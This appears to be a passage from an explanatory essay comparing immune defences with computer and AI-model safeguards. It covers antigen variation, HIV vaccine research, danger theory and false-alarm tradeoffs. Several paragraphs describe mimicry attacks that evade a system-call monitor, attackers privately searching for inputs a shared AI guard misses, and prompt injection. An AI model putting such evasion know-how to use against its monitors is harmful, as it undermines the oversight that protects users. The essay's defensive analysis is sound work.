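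In *DNA damage drives antigen diversification in Trypanosoma brucei*, Smith, Wang and colleagues (2026) triggered this diversification by cutting the parasites' active coat gene. The parasites repaired the cut by copying from similar genes, often inserting only about 46 letters of DNA. The new coats were different enough to help the parasites escape existing antibodies.

As with defences, the number of possible combinations is misleading, because nearly all the copying happened where two genes shared a stretch of DNA. For one coat, practically all changes to the exposed part came from the five other members of its gene family, out of more than 1,000 coat genes. Recombination also isn't essential for antigenic variation. *Variant antigen diversity in Trypanosoma vivax is not driven by recombination* finds that it contributes little to coat diversity in a related parasite that infects livestock.

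### Evolution and deliberate search

Pathogens vary at random, and only variants that survive and spread leave descendants. A human attacker or an AI agent with a copy of a defence can test attacks against it in private, lose little when one fails, and keep changes that don't help yet.

Suppose a parasite needs three changes to escape, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a new parasite and is fatal without the other two. The chance of all three occurring together is one in 10¹⁸. An attacker who can measure how close each attempt comes to success may be able to find the changes one at a time, in about three million random trials, or far fewer with a gradient. Recombination can narrow this gap for a pathogen, because a copied piece of DNA can bring in several changes at once.

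Researchers weakened one of the more successful immune-inspired defences by deliberately searching for attacks it would miss. Forrest's group had recorded the short sequences of system calls, or requests to the operating system, that a program normally makes. Normal use of the mail program sendmail produced only 891 different sequences of six calls. Several common intrusions into the programs they studied produced unfamiliar sequences, usually 1% to 20% of the total, so a monitor that looked for such sequences could detect them. Other researchers then designed mimicry attacks, which evade the monitor by using only familiar sequences. Somayaji reports that methods built to resist these attacks generally detect fewer attacks overall, raise many more false alarms, or both.

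Pathogens are hard to defend against because they evolve quickly. Somayaji points out that bacteria can reproduce every 20 minutes and humans about every 20 years, which allows some 526,000 bacterial generations for each human one. Pathogens can also weaken the immune response by producing the chemical signals that immune cells use to coordinate. The immune system has survived such attackers for a very long time, but this shows only that enough people lived to have children, which is a much lower standard than most computer systems have to meet.

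### HIV and the missing first match

HIV shows that the immune system can contain suitable cells and still fail to use them. A small proportion of infected people develop broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains of the virus. One of the best-studied types, the VRC01 class, binds the part of the virus that attaches to human cells. These antibodies need one of two inherited versions of a particular V segment and a light chain with an unusually short loop.

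In *VRC01-class precursor frequency in an African population*, Muthui, Kibet and colleagues (2026) looked for B cells with these features in 60 healthy Kenyan adults. They found such cells in 22 of the 28 people with enough data. Among those 22, the median frequency was one in 345,557 naive B cells, meaning cells that have not yet responded to a target. The typical frequency may be lower, because this median leaves out the six people in whom none were found. *Efficient isolation of rare B cells using next-generation antigen barcoding* cites earlier estimates ranging from one in 300,000 to one in 2.4 million.

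Even so, if half of a person's roughly 10¹¹ B cells are naive, the Kenyan median implies about 145,000 suitable cells. The bigger obstacle is that the unmutated forms of these antibodies typically don't bind HIV detectably, so an infection gives these cells little stimulus to multiply, and affinity maturation may never start.

Vaccine designers have tried to solve this by making an artificial target that the cells do bind. *Human immunoglobulin gene allelic variation impacts germline-targeting vaccine priming* describes an early trial in which 35 of 36 recipients developed VRC01-class B cells. At the higher dose, these made up a median of 0.13% of memory B cells. Further vaccines would still have to guide the cells towards broad protection, which no HIV vaccine has yet achieved. A random repertoire can thus contain useful starting cells that the real threat fails to select, and here people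 had to design a target to select them.

Immunity also depends on which parts a person inherits. Muthui and colleagues found that people with two copies of the more favourable version of the V segment had about four times as many suitable cells as people with one copy of it and one of an unsuitable version. Three of the 60 participants had neither of the two usual versions. Recombination cannot make up for a missing segment, although the team found one antibody built from another version that bound the artificial target about as well.

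### Which losses are acceptable?

Differences between people's immune systems help protect a population. The review *Explore antibody repertoire in the era of AI* reports that even identical twins have clearly different antibody repertoires. People also differ in their MHC molecules, which carry protein fragments to the surface of cells for T cells to inspect. If one person's MHC molecules can't carry fragments of a particular virus, another person's may.

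By contrast, millions of people may use the same AI model behind the same guard. Suppose a new attack has a 1% chance of beating any given guard, and a million people need protection. If they all share one guard, the attack has a 99% chance of working against nobody and a 1% chance of working against everyone. If each has an independent guard, the attack will almost certainly work against 9,700 to 10,300 of them. Independent guards don't lower the average, which is 10,000 in both cases, but they nearly eliminate the risk that one attack works against everyone.

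Differences between individuals' defences help a species survive, but the same variety can make a secret easier to steal. If 1,000 sites hold the same confidential file and each has an independent 1% chance of letting an attack through, the attacker has a 99.996% chance of getting the file from at least one of them. If all the sites share one defence, the chance is 1%. This only covers a single attack, though. Someone who can try many different attacks may eventually beat the shared defence too, and will then have access to every site.

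People's immune systems may also be more alike than their antibody sequences suggest. Raybould and colleagues predicted the shapes of antibody binding sites in ten people and found that 27,389 of 896,328 shapes, about 3%, occurred in all ten. Random sampling would have produced about four. *Maturation of the Human Immunoglobulin Heavy Chain Repertoire With Age* reports even more overlap among 53 people. On average, 84.1% of a person's groups of related sequences were unique to that person, but 57% of the groups based on structure occurred in everyone.

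The two figures for shared structures probably differ so much because the studies sorted antibodies in different ways. Both studies rely on predicted structures, and Raybould and colleagues also had to pair heavy and light chains by computer. If similar shapes do recognise similar targets, different people's antibodies recognise some of the same targets and miss some of the same ones. Consistent with this, only a small proportion of people infected with HIV develop broad antibodies against it.

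Computer defences may also have less time to respond than the immune system does. The immune response to a new pathogen can take days to build up, which is often soon enough if the infection starts small and other defences slow it down. An attack on a computer may finish in seconds. Somayaji tried to gain time with pH, an addition to the Linux operating system that slows down programs behaving unusually. A related method, which HP has sold in some routers, limits how quickly a computer can make new network connections. Such delays help against a worm that needs thousands of connections, but not against an attacker who needs to steal only one file.

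### Self, purpose and false alarms

The set of body molecules that the immune system must avoid attacking is fairly stable. All living things contain proteins, so the immune system can use protein fragments to detect many kinds of pathogen. Forrest and colleagues note that relying on proteins also has limits, since it gives no protection against radiation.

Normal computer activity is less stable. In a four-month trial, Forrest and colleagues' record of a printing program's normal behaviour grew from 171 sequences after the first month to 354 by the end, mostly because of network errors under heavy load. A detector using only the first month's record could have raised alarms about many of these harmless additions.

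Requests to a language model pose a harder problem, because a harmful request may differ from a harmless one only in its purpose. A nurse and a poisoner could ask the same question about the lethal dose of a medicine, and a guard that checks only the wording cannot tell them apart. If one in 1,000 people who send that question intends harm, blocking it stops 999 harmless requests for every harmful one.

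Adding detectors does not help a guard distinguish identical requests made for different purposes. The holes in negative selection are less severe, because a foreign string in a hole still differs from every protected string, and another matching rule may catch it. The guard needs other information, such as the user's role or the rest of the conversation. Or designers can decide that some information is too dangerous to give anyone, as they do with constitutional classifiers. The guard then no longer has to judge purpose, but it will refuse some people with legitimate reasons for asking.

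The immune system's closest equivalent to a false alarm is an autoimmune reaction, in which it attacks the body's own cells. Somayaji points out that even a successful immune response usually kills some healthy cells, and in extreme cases does more damage than the pathogen. The body can replace many of those cells, but a company may be much less willing to block legitimate customers, or a hospital to shut down a computer because it behaves unusually.

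Forrest and colleagues preferred a layer that misses some attacks to one that raises many false alarms, because another layer might catch what the first misses. This makes sense only if the layers miss different attacks, and tests of language-model safeguards give little reason to assume they do.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to respond only when several antibodies bind the same molecule. Petrella calculates that the number of molecules that at least one antibody in a group recognises grows roughly in proportion to the group's size, while the number that several recognise at once falls exponentially as more are required to bind. Requiring several to bind therefore makes the response less likely to harm the body by mistake.

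### Danger theory

Danger theory, which the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in the 1990s, holds that the immune system responds to signs of damage rather than distinguishing self from nonself. This could explain why the body usually tolerates food and harmless gut bacteria. *How tissue injury alarms the immune system and causes a systemic inflammatory response syndrome* gives other puzzles, including why a pregnant woman does not reject her fetus, although half of its genes come from the father.

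In *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*, Aickelin and Cayzer (2002) describe how an immune response would start under the danger theory. A cell that is under stress or dies unnaturally sends out an alarm signal. Nearby cells collect molecules from the area and present them to B cells and T cells. A B cell or T cell becomes active only if its receptor matches a molecule and it receives a confirming signal. It dies if it gets a match without the signal, and the signal alone has no effect on it.

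For computers, Aickelin and Cayzer suggest danger signals such as unusual memory use, inappropriate disk activity and programs that end abnormally. Suppose a detector flags 3% of harmless sessions, and 1% of harmless sessions show signs of damage for unrelated reasons. If the two are independent, requiring both a flag and signs of damage before raising an alarm reduces false alarms to 0.03% of harmless sessions. But if the detector flags 90% of attacks and 80% of attacks cause visible damage, requiring both catches only 72% of attacks, again assuming independence. Aickelin and Cayzer's paper is conceptual and does not measure these effects in practice.

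The theory suits computers only when damage is visible early. Copying a confidential file may not disturb the computer at all. A language model's harmful answer may cause damage months later, where neither the model nor its guard can detect it. Prompt injection fits better, because users may notice that their agent has done something wrong. AgentAntibody relies on user reports, which are close to a danger signal.

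Immunologists still disagree about danger theory. Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, describe its mixed reception and examine whether "danger" is clearly defined. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* notes that the theory must still explain how the body tells danger from non-danger, much as the older theory had to explain how it tells self from nonself. Surgery, for example, damages tissue without any infection.

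Duhamel and Salzet (2025) write in *Self or nonself* that immunologists now see self as something that changes with context, although removing self-reactive cells remains central to many immune processes. Engineers don't need to settle this debate. Aickelin and Cayzer say they care whether the idea produces better systems, even if it turns out to be wrong about the body.

### What carries over

Some features of immunity do work in computers, often through mechanisms that have little in common with biological ones. One example is diversity between copies of a program. Many attacks depend on knowing where a program keeps its code and data in memory. Address space layout randomisation changes these locations, so these attacks fail while the program behaves as before. By 2007 it was part of Windows Vista and many versions of Linux.

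Varying a detail of a system can stop an attack that depends on that detail, but retraining an image classifier may change millions of parameters and still leave it open to the same attack.

Other features of immunity also depend on particular conditions:

| Feature | Condition for using it in a computer system |
|---|---|
| Random detectors made in advance | Normal activity is stable and looks different from attacks |
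| A different defence for each copy | Attacks depend on what varies, and losing some copies is acceptable |
| Several layers of defence | The layers miss different attacks |
| Confirmation by a second signal | Harmless activity rarely produces both signals, and attacks produce both early enough |
| Learning after the first match | Someone or something notices early cases, and later attacks resemble them |
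| Replaceable parts | The system can stop or restart a part without losing anything essential |

Parts are easier to replace in software than in hardware. Somayaji and colleagues proposed small monitoring programs that could slow, stop or restart other programs. The system would regularly replace these monitors with new ones, so an attacker could not disable the defence at a single fixed point. But restarting a program cannot recover information it has already sent to an attacker.
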